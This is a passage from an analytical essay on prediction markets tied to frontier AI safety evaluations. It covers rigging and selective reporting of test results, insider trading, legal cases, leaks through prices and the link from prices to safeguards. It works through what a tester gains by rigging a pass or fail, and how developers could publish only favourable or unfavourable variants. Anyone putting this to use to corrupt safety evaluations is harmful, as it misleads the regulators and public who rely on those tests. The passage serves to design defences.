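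Selective reporting is the best documented of these methods. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the study's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The cut-offs in the seven Gemini contracts on Polymarket ran from 1460 to 1520, so a gain that large could move a model from below the lowest cut-off to above the highest. The researchers also entered their own variants on the real site and found that a company can gain even when its variants are identical, because scores depend partly on luck in the voting and the company can publish the highest one.

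A developer that wanted to look safe could do the reverse. Suppose three variants each have an independent 60% chance of reaching Harbor's cut-off. If the developer sees all three results and publishes only the lowest, the chance that the published result reaches the cut-off falls from 60% to about 22% (0.60³). Results from real variants would be less independent, so the effect would be smaller.

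Declarations are even easier to control than scores. In its June proposal, the CFTC was wary of sports contracts that pay on a referee's call, because such calls come down to "a small number of discrete human decisions" by identifiable people. It was much less concerned about final scores, which depend on many players, and where a player who tries to lose will often do noticeably worse than usual. The sports provisions don't cover AI, but a company's announcement that its model is Critical is much like a referee's call. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports a similar warning from the agency about bets on whether a person will say certain words. A contract on whether OpenAI's chief executive will call the next model "Critical" would be such a bet.

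### What rigging a test would pay

Imagine a tester who can guarantee that a model will pass while the contract still trades at 10 cents. Under the scoring rule, someone who moves the price from *p*₀ to *p* and wins earns *b* ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀). If she buys until the price reaches 99 cents, with *b* at $5,000, her profit is:

5,000 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.10) ≈ $11,500

She has to put up about $22,500 to earn the $11,500. Stopping once the price reaches 90 cents would be more sensible, since she would still earn about $11,000 for less than half the outlay. She could also earn more than $11,500, because the rule caps the sponsor's loss but not her winnings. If other traders think she is mistaken and push the price back to 10 cents, she can buy again and take another $11,500 from them.

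Guaranteeing a fail would pay her far less, because the most she can earn by moving the price from 10 cents to 1 cent is 5,000 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.90), or $477. When traders already consider a danger unlikely, the market therefore offers very little to someone who wants to hide it. At a starting price of 50 cents, a false pass and a false fail would each pay about $3,400.

These sums are tiny compared with what the result may be worth to the developer. Suppose a new model will add $1 billion a year to a company's revenue, which is plausible given that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. Each day's delay would then postpone about $2.7 million in revenue, roughly 240 times the tester's profit, and two weeks' delay would postpone about $38 million. Even if only a tenth of that revenue were profit, the developer's profit from a single day would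 be more than 20 times the tester's.

A result can also trigger expensive safeguards without delaying a launch. In August 2026, partly because of the Astra evaluation, OpenAI paused one stage of training and held back its largest planned run. A developer that wanted to avoid such measures would have a strong reason to test less rigorously even if no prediction market existed. Arena's favoured companies also benefited from private testing without placing any bets, since a high ranking is good advertising.

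The market, then, adds almost nothing to a company's temptation to cheat, but it may matter more to an individual. A junior tester with no shares in the developer gains nothing from an earlier launch, but $11,500 could be more than a month's pay. A leaderboard employee or a contractor who marks answers may be in the same position. Any new incentive to cheat would mainly affect people like these, whom the public relies on to be neutral.

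### Defences and their costs

An exchange can limit how much each person may stake. With a limit of $1,000, the tester who can guarantee a pass would earn about $4,800 instead of $11,500. But the limit also applies to the virologist who believes that a contract at 50 cents is worth 80. She could move the price only to 59 cents, and her expected profit would fall from about $960 to $470, well below what a day of her time is worth. The price would reach 80 cents only if five people with her opinion traded, and there may not be that many.

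Limits also fail if one person trades through several accounts. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that American exchanges must collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, just before the period that the draft contract covers. This should make duplicate accounts easier to find, but it will help less when a tester asks a relative to place the bet.

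Publishing another forecast beside the price is much cheaper. Manifold's prices recovered about twice as far when the same question was on Metaculus, probably because traders could check the price against another forecast. Harbor's sponsor could display the trend line and the median of a small survey. If the price suddenly fell to 20 cents while both stayed near 40, the ministry would know to ask why. But traders may copy the published numbers, and the market would then add less information.

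The ministry could also use an average price instead of the latest one. If a manipulator knocks 20 cents off the price for the last day of a two-week period, the average falls by only 1.4 cents. CFTC staff have a related concern. According to Foley & Lardner's *24/7 Trading and Clearing*, they think exchanges should avoid contracts that settle at night or on weekends, because prices are easier to distort when few people are trading. But an average also reacts slowly to real news. If a leaked result sends the price from 20 to 60 cents on the last day, the two-week average is only 23 cents. Averaging also does little against a manipulator who trades early, since Manifold's prices had recovered less than halfway after 60 days.

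All of these measures protect the price or limit the winnings from a bet. To protect the score, the sponsor has to look at the testing itself. An independent tester stops the developer from marking its own model, but the developer still controls access, and a tester who publishes embarrassing results may worry about losing it. Business relationships can also make a tester's independence doubtful, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation methods have such relationships with the companies whose models they rank. Hidden questions do make it harder for developers to train for the test, so publishing everything isn't a simple solution. A ministry or a shared fund could pay Harbor so that the developer doesn't, but it would have to cover the price of a full evaluation.

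Harbor could also write down its tasks, prompts, stopping rules and marking scheme before it receives the model, and leave a sealed copy with someone else. This wouldn't prevent Harbor from departing from the plan, but anyone could compare the plan with what Harbor did after the test. Rasooly and Rozzi registered their own experiment in this way. They later found that 32 of the 849 markets they had traded in didn't meet their selection rules, so they dropped those markets, disclosed the change and reported that it made no difference to their main results.

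Sealing the whole plan would withhold information that traders need, though. A virologist can't forecast a test that she knows nothing about, and participants in the replication markets could read the full plan for each study. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of attempts, the tools and the marking scheme but keep the tasks secret. Committing to a plan also gives testers less freedom to follow up surprises. If Harbor notices on the third day that a different prompt works much better, it should try it and tell the ministry, but the contract would have to settle on the planned version, so the official score would understate what Harbor had learned.

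Splitting one large contract into many small ones reduces the profit from rigging any one of them. If the sponsor divides its $5,000 among ten contracts with *b* at $500, moving one from 10 to 99 cents earns about $1,150. To change the median of the ten prices, a manipulator has to push at least five of them. But a correct opinion about one contract also earns only a tenth as much, so the virologist will take part only if a day's research helps her with most of them. And if all ten depend on the same model and the same tester, a developer that hands over a weakened version can change every result at once. Covering tests by different groups protects much better against this, but it requires paying for several evaluations and persuading the developer to give each group enough access.

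## Traders who already know the result

A tester who sees a score before the public does can make money from it without changing it. Clause seven of the draft contract is meant to prevent this by barring the staff and contractors of OpenAI and Harbor from trading, though they are also the people with the best information.

Without the developer's internal results, a market price can be much less accurate. For example, a contract might trade at 50 cents when staff who have seen those results would put the chance of a pass at either 90% or 10%. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the staff would average a Brier score of 0.09, while the public price would score 0.25 (lower is better). In the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, replacing ordinary forecasters with elite ones improved the score by only about 0.02 on the same scale.

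Letting the staff trade has drawbacks too. They would win money from people who know less, and some of those people would then stop trading. Their bets could also reveal something the developer has good reason to hide, such as the existence of a model worth stealing.

### The case for letting them in

Robin Hanson has long argued that prediction markets should tolerate insider trading, because they exist to inform the people who read their prices and insiders know the most. A company that wants to keep a secret can forbid its own staff to trade, so the exchange doesn't have to. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, used to make a similar case. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising his exchange in 2025 because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

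Hanson's scoring rule partly answers the complaint about fairness. Under it, a trader's profit depends only on the outcome and the price before and after her own trade. If a virologist moves the price from 50 to 80 cents, a tester who trades after her can't change what she gains or loses. If nobody else trades, the tester's winnings all come from the sponsor, who wanted to buy information anyway.

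If the virologist sees a 40% chance that a tester has already traded and left her no profit, her expected profit from a day's research falls from $1,000 to about $600, and she will probably do something else that day. She might also mistake the tester's price for an error and bet against it. Prices in a market that allows insiders to trade could therefore stay inaccurate for months, while experts keep away, and become very accurate just before the result comes out. A ministry that needs months to prepare would prefer accurate prices early, even if the final prices were less accurate.

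### How an insider's knowledge reaches the price

Albert Kyle's 1985 model, on which Hanson and Oprea built theirs, shows how quickly a price comes to reflect what an insider knows. In the model, one insider knows what the contract will pay. Other people trade for unrelated reasons and are as likely to buy as to sell. Dealers set the price after seeing the total of all orders, but can't tell who placed them.

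In one example, a contract pays 5 cents for each of Harbor's 20 tasks that the model completes. The public expects it to complete ten, so the price is 50 cents, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. Other people's orders add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider is a tester who knows that the model completed 16 tasks, which makes the contract worth 80 cents.

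1. The dealers know that heavy buying may come from an insider, so they raise the price by 1 cent for every 100 shares that people buy on balance.
2. The tester knows this too. If she buys *x* shares, she expects a profit of *x*(0.30 − 0.0001*x*) dollars, which is largest at 1,500 shares.
3. Her order raises the price by 15 cents, so on average it ends at 65 cents, halfway to the truth. She expects to make 1,500 × $0.15 = $225.

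The dealers' rate comes from a formula:

λ = σ_v ÷ (2σ_u) = $0.20 ÷ 2,000 = $0.0001 per share

Here σ_v is the uncertainty about the contract's value and σ_u is the typical size of other people's net orders. At this rate the dealers break even, because averaged over all the scores the tester might have seen, they lose $100 to her and gain $100 from everyone else. If other people traded four times as much, she would buy four times as many shares and earn four times as much, but the price would still move only halfway, so readers would learn no more from it.

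An insider who can trade repeatedly spreads her purchases out, because she profits from the gap between the price and the truth and has no reason to close it early. In Kyle's version with continuous trading, the price moves towards the truth at a steady average pace and gets there only as trading ends. Over ten days, it would climb from 50 to 80 cents at about 3 cents a day, with random ups and downs from other people's orders. Two insiders who knew the same score would probably trade faster, since each would worry about the other closing the gap first.

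When some traders may already know the result, everyone else gets worse prices. Suppose many yes-or-no contracts are each worth 50 cents on public information, and one order in five comes from an insider who knows the result. Out of 100 orders, about 50 will be purchases of "yes". Insiders make ten of those purchases, and all ten win. Traders who are guessing make the other 40, and half of those win. Because 60% of purchases win, anyone selling "yes" has to charge 60 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, a careful buyer will offer only 40 cents. A guesser therefore loses an average of 10 cents a share on each trade, which is a good reason not to trade.

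### Bets on AI companies

Insiders at AI companies appear to have traded on prediction markets already, though the known cases involve product launches and search data, not evaluations. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, according to the report, which is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

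Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on signs such as account age, trading history and bet size. A wallet is an account on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows every bet but not the owner's name. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded again.

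These patterns are suspicious but prove little about any one wallet. A rumour can bring many new customers to the same contract, and one person can own 13 wallets. Altman's return was already in the news when the wallet's owner bet on it.

In a smaller case in December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information found that four of the accounts had together made over $13,000.

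The best documented case involves a Google software engineer, whom federal prosecutors charged in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket contracts about Google's internal data between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. In September he asked the court to dismiss the charges, and there has been no ruling or verdict so far.

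*Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the engineer allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the year's top trending person in Google searches, then placed new bets when internal data showed another singer in the lead. Google said that he had used a tool available to all its employees. A ban that covers only the team responsible for a secret would not have applied to him, and an AI developer that shares evaluation results on an internal page would have the same problem.

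### What outsiders could have learned

| Event | When suspected insiders began to bet | What their bets suggested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's browser | Up to 40 hours before | The launch was imminent |
| GPT-5.2 | Up to about a week before | OpenAI would release a model by 13 December |
| Google's search list | Up to seven weeks before | One name in October, a different one later |

The first two rows would have been of little use to anyone planning safety measures. A few days' notice of a release date doesn't show what the model can do, and OpenAI was about to announce both products anyway.

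The Google case offered much more notice, but the early information was wrong. In October, the internal data was only a forecast of the final list, and anyone who copied the alleged bets on Lamar would have lost money. The same could easily happen with an AI model. Staff might see an early version fail a test and bet heavily on "no", but the model might then pass after another month of training. Outsiders who assumed that the staff knew the answer would read too much into the price.

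Outsiders also have to recognise an insider's bet when they see it. Thirteen new wallets look incriminating after the launch, but before it they look much like those of Polymarket's many other new customers with strong opinions.

### What the law forbids

American commodities law generally lets people trade on information the other side lacks. A farmer may trade wheat futures while knowing the state of her own crop. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, which prohibits fraud and manipulation, applies to insiders mainly when they misappropriate information. They do this by trading on important nonpublic facts in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with those facts, or after obtaining them by deception.

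A Harbor tester who bets on results after promising to keep them confidential would break the rule, but a virologist who bets after working out the likely result from published papers would not. OpenAI would not breach a duty of confidence by betting on its own secret, although the exchange's rules and the law on manipulation could still prohibit it. The rule mainly protects the owner of the secret and only indirectly benefits the people who lose the bet.

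Rule 180.1 covers swaps, futures and sales of commodities, so prosecutors can apply it to an event contract only if the contract falls into one of those categories. The statute defines swaps to include payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* reports that courts disagree about when event contracts qualify as swaps, and that federal enforcement power depends on whether they do.

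The Google engineer's lawyers say that his bets don't qualify. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes their argument that a definition broad enough to include the most-searched person of the year would also include a charity raffle. They also say that the information had no commercial value to Google. Both arguments would be weaker for a contract on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The Astra result had commercial consequences because it helped to stop a stage of OpenAI's training at "great cost", and a rival would pay a lot to know such a result early.

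Their other argument could matter more for AI testers, many of whom work outside the United States. The engineer lived in Zurich and used Polymarket's international platform, which is run by a Panama-based company and closed to Americans. *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, a Law360 article by lawyers, predicts that the case will help clarify how far American agencies can police foreign trading. The same question would arise if a tester in London bet on that platform.

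In the first such case to reach trial, prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, of winning more than $400,000 by betting on the secret military operation that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They say he helped to plan it. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the court has left the swap question for the trial. He is also charged with unlawfully using government information for personal gain, a charge that a tester at an American government agency could presumably face too.

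### What exchanges and employers check

The CFTC approved its rule on traders' identities on 23 November 2026. The rule requires exchanges to send the agency a daily file with each trader's name, address, contact details, occupation and employer (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*). The file must also identify anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it. The proposed version also required exchanges to keep the data for at least five years after a contract ends, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC publishes notice of proposed rulemaking for prediction markets*.

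Parts of the new reporting system start on 29 January 2027, but exchanges have 12 months from the rule's publication to deliver the identity files. The draft contract on Harbor's test settles or expires by the end of September 2027, probably before the CFTC receives any of these files. The contract's sponsor would have to ask the exchange to collect the names of traders' employers earlier.

Knowing a trader's employer makes it easy to spot an OpenAI engineer who trades under her own name, but not a contractor who lists only a staffing agency. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* lists the kinds of event that prompted the proposal, including company events and entertainment outcomes that a limited group of people know in advance. An AI evaluation result would fit that description well.

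The exchanges have tightened their own rules. In February 2026, Kalshi banned two people it accused of insider trading, one of them a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. By August it was checking traders' employment in selected markets, according to *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026). Polymarket now forbids trading by anyone who might hold confidential information about a contract or could influence its outcome. This rule contrasts with Coplan's earlier enthusiasm, and it is harder to enforce because Polymarket's international platform doesn't require customers to identify themselves.

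Employers can act without proving a crime. OpenAI's policy prohibits staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, and The Information reports that more companies are extending their share trading rules to cover these markets. Such a ban is harder to enforce for prediction markets than for shares. An employer can ask a broker for copies of an employee's share trades, but Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* points out that some exchanges let the public trade without a broker. A developer could instead require staff and outside testers to declare their prediction market accounts and agree to the same ban before they get access to the model.

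### When a bet gives away a secret

The best evidence on leaks comes from bets on military action. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group, studied long shots on Polymarket, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. *Insider Betting on Polymarket* (Schneier, 2026) reports that these bets won 14% of the time across the whole exchange, 25% in politics and about 52% in markets on military and defence actions. A bet at 35 cents breaks even if it wins 35% of the time, so someone who put the same amount on every military long shot would have made a profit of at least about 49%.

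The Anti-Corruption Data Collective then looked for the most likely insiders by selecting wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long shots. It reports in *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* that 152 such wallets in military markets won more than $8 million combined. Choosing wallets because they won makes some lucky gamblers look like insiders. If each of the 12,355 wallets in the data had placed one bet with a 14% chance of winning, about 1,700 would have had a perfect record by luck. The group accepts that luck may explain some cases, though it is a poor explanation for a 52% win rate across all military long shots.

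Other traders seem to watch for insiders' bets. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War* describes an account that bet nearly $9,000 on an American strike on Iran, starting about ten hours before the June 2025 attack. According to NDTV's *Inside "Orcas"*, a suspected insider's bet in the hours before those strikes attracted copycat bets of $200,000 from an automated trader and $100,000 from a wealthy one. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* argues that if speculators can follow such bets as they happen, foreign intelligence agencies can too.

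In Kyle's model, one insider releases information slowly. But once other traders recognise her and copy her trades, a small bet can move the price a long way within hours. A limit on stakes would reduce a tester's winnings but not the leak, because the copycats bet their own money. The new CFTC rule may help them, because it requires exchanges to publish the time, size and price of every trade as soon as practicable, though not the trader's identity.

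Patient insiders are harder to spot by searching for sudden large bets from new accounts, which tends to catch careless ones. Van Dyke is not among the 152 wallets because he allegedly built up his position slowly, as the insider in Kyle's model would.

People can learn a lot of confidential information from the price of an evaluation contract. For example, a contract on whether OpenAI will rate any model Critical for cybersecurity by the end of June might trade at 8 cents in March, then jump to 60 cents overnight with no public news. Observers could infer that OpenAI has an unannounced model, that testing has begun and that the results are alarming. A foreign agency would learn which company to break into, and that it should hurry before security gets tighter. A rival company might speed up its own training.

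An insider's bet does more harm the longer the developer stays silent. OpenAI announced its finding on Astra within a day of reaching it, so a bet would have given someone trying to steal the model only a few days' extra warning. The risk is greater when a company needs weeks to secure an unannounced model, or when Anthropic takes most of the 30 days it allows itself to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model.

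Leaking a military secret also does more harm than leaking an evaluation result. A few hours' warning of an air strike lets the target move, whereas news that a model has passed a biology test gives nobody the model or the method. Early news of a result can also help defenders, such as a hospital that has put off fixing its computer systems. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective wants outright bans on the markets most vulnerable to insiders, because investigations take months while copycats act at once. A ban seems right for contracts on unannounced models with dangerous cyber abilities, but it would be excessive for contracts on models that are already public, where there is little left to steal or reveal.

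Clause seven closes the market when testing starts, which reveals the start date. The exchange could avoid this by ending trading on a date fixed months in advance, such as 15 January 2027. Prices would then not reflect any news between that date and the test, but the replication markets reached most of their accuracy within a week of opening, so the loss may be acceptable. Under either rule, another exchange could still keep a similar contract open.

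### Betting on a danger or reporting it

The public has an interest in knowing some of these secrets. If a company doesn't disclose that its model could help people make weapons, an insider's bet might be the only sign outsiders can see. Supporters of insider trading can reasonably argue that a leak through the market price is better than no warning.

A report to a regulator is more useful than a market price because it can include the test results, the name of the model and the reasons for concern. A price of 60 cents includes none of these and could come from a rumour. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, but no comparable law protects employees who bet.

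A bet can also make a prompt and accurate report less likely. The insider in Kyle's model earns more by letting the information out slowly, so an employee who is betting has a reason to delay her report until she has finished buying. After that, she gains from exaggerating the danger. The company's lawyers would point this out, and people could discount an honest warning because its author stood to make a few thousand dollars. Anyone who plans to report a danger should stay out of the market, and a regulator would be wise to ask whether they did.

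However, whistleblower channels don't cover everything worth knowing. An engineer may think there's a 40% chance that next year's model will cross a threshold while her managers plan as if the chance were 5%. Nobody has broken a law or hidden a result, so she has nothing to report. A market or survey inside the company could record her estimate without making it public.

### A market behind closed doors

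A closed market admits only people who are already allowed to see confidential results. They could all work for one developer, or they could include outside evaluators whom the developer has approved. Such a market can use what the staff know without letting them win money from the public.

Researchers who trained the model, security staff and people who ran earlier evaluations should be allowed to trade, since they all have something to contribute. Anyone who will run or mark the test should give a separate written forecast instead, so that they aren't tempted to influence the result to win a bet. Trading should stop before the test starts. Anyone inside the company who has seen the result should report it, since paying them to trade on it would waste the prize.

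Cleared testers from several organisations would bring broader knowledge, but they also know other companies' secrets. A tester who has just seen a rival's model improve sharply could use that knowledge to forecast OpenAI's next result. Her agreement with the rival would have to allow this, and the rival might well refuse.

Staff shouldn't have to risk their savings on their employer's models. Play money avoids that, but a single prize for the richest trader encourages wild bets, because only first place wins anything. Google largely solved this problem with a raffle. If every unit of play money buys one ticket, someone who doubles her money roughly doubles her chance of winning.

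With 60 traders, 1,000 tickets each and a $10,000 prize, each trader starts with a one-in-60 chance of winning, worth about $167. A trader who doubles their tickets to 2,000 of the 60,000 doubles that value to about $333. The extra $167 wouldn't pay for a day of a virologist's research, but the staff did most of their research as part of their jobs.

Traders need to see the market price, or they are just answering a survey. The people who decide on safeguards also need to see it, and at OpenAI they would include the Safety Advisory Group and the board. Each additional person who sees the price could use it to bet elsewhere. An internal price of 85% is valuable inside information, so a company needs a strict ban on outside trading before it opens such a market.

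Career pressure can discourage employees from betting that a model will prove dangerous, because they would be betting that their colleagues' launch will be late. Google's staff were too optimistic about their own projects, and managers at several firms closed markets that forecast trouble. An outside firm could run the accounts under pseudonyms and pay prizes privately, so that managers see only the price and not who traded.

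False names give traders little protection in a small group. If four employees understand the virology test and the price jumps an hour after their meeting, their manager can guess who traded. The operator could process each week's orders together and publish one new price every Friday. The price would react more slowly, but nobody could match a trade to a meeting.

A scored, anonymous survey would avoid several of these difficulties, and surveys predicted nearly as well as markets in the replication projects. A survey would suit a company with only a few relevant experts. A market makes more sense when dozens of people learn different things over several months and can correct the price as they learn.

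Outsiders learn nothing from a closed market until the company publishes its prices, and the company could publish only the ones that make it look prudent. To prevent this, it could give a regulator the full list of contracts before trading opens, then release every closing price once the result is public, or after a fixed period such as 90 days if the result stays secret. Individual trades should remain confidential.

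The company can prove that it didn't alter a price between the close of trading and the price's release. On the day trading closes, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the file that contains the price. Editing the file would change the hash, so when the company later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The file must also contain a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could calculate the hash for every price from 1 to 99 cents and see which one matches.

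Companies may resist honest publication more than any other part. If staff put the chance of a Critical rating at 60% in the same month that the company told a regulator it saw no sign of danger, the regulator would want an explanation, and so would anyone who later sued the company over an accident. The company's lawyers may therefore advise against creating such a record.

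## From a price to a safety decision

If a company's staff price a Critical rating at 60 cents, implying a 60% chance, and the company changes nothing, it has either ignored a warning or decided that the chance was too low to justify the expense of acting. A regulator can tell which only if the company wrote down beforehand what price would make it act.

### The price at which to act

Suppose preparing safeguards early costs a developer $10 million, whatever the evaluation finds. If the developer waits and the model then crosses a capability threshold, not having safeguards ready costs $50 million, mostly from halted research and a late launch. The expected cost of waiting is $50 million multiplied by the chance of a crossing, so it equals the cost of preparing when that chance is 20%. This is the developer's action point, above which it should prepare and below which it should wait.

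The developer's own estimate is 15%, so it waits, at an average cost of 0.75. It then learns that a market on the evaluation will open early enough to help. It expects the price to end up at 40 cents, with a chance of 0.3, or at about 4.3 cents. (The two prices average 15 cents, as they should if traders start with the same information as the developer.)

At 40 cents: prepare, at a cost of 1

At 4.3 cents: wait, at an average cost of 5 × 0.043 ≈ 0.21

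Average cost: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.21 ≈ 0.45

The forecast saves 0.30, or $3 million, far more than the few thousand dollars a sponsor might spend on a subsidy. A perfect forecast would save 0.60, because the developer would then pay the cost of 1 only in the 15% of cases that need safeguards.

Now suppose the price will end at either 18 cents, again with a probability of 0.3, or 13.7 cents. Both prices are below the 20% action point, so the developer waits either way and its average cost stays at 0.75. The forecast therefore has no value to this developer, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

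The same forecast could be worth something to someone who would lose more by being caught unprepared. If that loss were 6.5 instead of 5, the action point would be about 15%, between the prices of 18 and 13.7 cents, and the forecast would save about 0.05, or $500,000. Before paying for the market, a sponsor should therefore ask who will use the price and what that person would do at different levels.

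In practice, developers prepare in stages, and each stage becomes worthwhile at its own probability. Suppose that listing the computer systems it would have to isolate costs a developer 0.1 and cuts the cost of being caught unprepared from 5 to 4. The list is then worth making at any probability above 10%, so a developer whose estimate is 15% should make it now, without needing a market.

A biased price can still be useful if the user knows the bias. If past contracts at 10 cents paid out 20% of the time, a developer that wants to start preparing at a 20% probability should start when the price reaches 10 cents. Timing is harder to correct for. If safeguards take three months to build, a price that reaches 40 cents only two weeks before the test comes too late for most of that work.

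*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by the head of a risk-forecasting group called Sentinel, proposes releasing money when a forecast reaches a set level. For example, a funder could promise $100 million for use after an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, and release it early if a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. The expected cost would be low for funders who doubt the threat. If a funder sees a 2% chance that the forecast will ever reach 50%, the expected cost of promising to release the money at that level is $2 million. Releasing the money in stages would help against manipulation, because someone who pushed the forecast past one level would unlock only part of it.

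### From a test result to a harm

A developer can estimate what a late launch would cost. A health ministry cares about deaths, which no evaluation measures, so it also needs an estimate of how much a given result changes the risk.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and virology, experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no assumption about AI and then under several. Multiplying each median by 100,000 gives a minimum for the expected number of deaths.

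| Assumption | Median risk in 2028 | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

One safeguard makes it harder for users to bypass models' refusals. The other is a law that requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they would prevent at least 850 expected deaths if AI had this ability. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million a year, governments will pay $1 million to prevent one death, and the safeguards have no other benefits. Governments should then introduce them once the chance that AI has the ability passes $100 million ÷ $850 million, or about 12%. A market could estimate that chance if somebody wrote a contract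 on a laboratory trial with non-experts.

Parry and colleagues asked a similar question about the Active Site trial. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices with AI completed the three core tasks, against 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because someone who can make a virus still has to want to cause an epidemic, choose a suitable virus and avoid getting caught.

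The estimates vary so much between people that a ministry should hesitate to rely on any one of them. Before the trial results came out, the middle half of the respondents put the risk of an outbreak anywhere from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. When they learned that AI had given novices no significant help, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

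People's estimates for a hypothetical result may also differ from the ones they would give once the result is known. When Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, OpenAI's o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the median estimate was 0.3%. They asked a different group, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. Their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, but that should have raised the figure. People may also give a condition more weight when a survey singles it out than when it is one fact among many. A ministry that plans to act on a conditional estimate should ask for a new one after the result comes in.

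Even a sincere conditional estimate doesn't measure cause and effect. An expert who hears that AI will match top virologists by early 2026 learns about its ability in virology, but also that AI in general is advancing faster than she thought. Some of the rise to 1.5% may reflect those other advances. If so, making models worse at this one test would not bring the risk back down to 0.3%.

### Contracts that the decision can change

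So far, the decision has not affected the contract's outcome. A ministry can order a study or stock up on vaccines without changing how many of Harbor's 20 tasks the model completes. A contract on a harm is different, because the purpose of acting is to make that harm less likely.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if someone uses a new model in a major cyberattack within a year. The chance is 30% without extra safeguards and 5% with them, and the developer has announced that it will add them if the price reaches 20 cents. If the developer does as it announced, no price is correct, because the contract is worth 5 cents at any price of 20 cents or more and 30 cents at any lower price. The price can settle at 20 cents only if traders think there is a 40% chance that the developer will keep its word, since 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20. A steady price of 20 cents would therefore mostly reflect how reliable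 traders think the developer is.

| Decision | Outcome it leaves alone | Outcome it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry pays for a laboratory study | Harbor's score for the model | Whether anyone reports a new danger this year |
| A developer tightens security | Harbor's score for the model | Whether someone steals the model |
| A developer pauses training | The score of a finished model | The score and release date of the next model |

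The left-hand outcomes make better contracts for planning, which is another reason to bet on evaluation scores rather than harms. A decision based on the price usually won't affect these outcomes, but it can. If a developer reacts to a high price by removing virology papers from its training data, the next model's score may fall, and the people who forecast a high score will look wrong even though their warning was useful.

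### Markets on the choice itself

A conditional market is meant to forecast what each option would lead to. An exchange could list one contract on whether a serious incident will follow if a developer releases a model on time, and another on whether one will follow if the developer delays it by three months. Once the developer chooses, the exchange cancels all trades in the contract for the other option. In 2000 Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government built on such markets. Voters would choose the goals, and the government would use market prices to judge which policies would achieve them.

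The difficulty is that developers don't choose at random whether to delay. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and that a delay lets the developer halve the chance of an incident whether or not its model is dangerous. Internal tests show the developer, but not traders, fairly reliably whether the model is dangerous.

| | Dangerous model (20%) | Ordinary model (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident after release on time | 40% | 4% |
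| Chance of an incident after a delay | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that the developer delays | 90% | 10% |

The developer delays 26% of its models (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). Of those, 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%, are dangerous. Of the models it releases on time, fewer than 3% are. Well-informed traders will therefore set these prices:

Incident after a delay: 0.69 × 20% + 0.31 × 2% ≈ 14 cents

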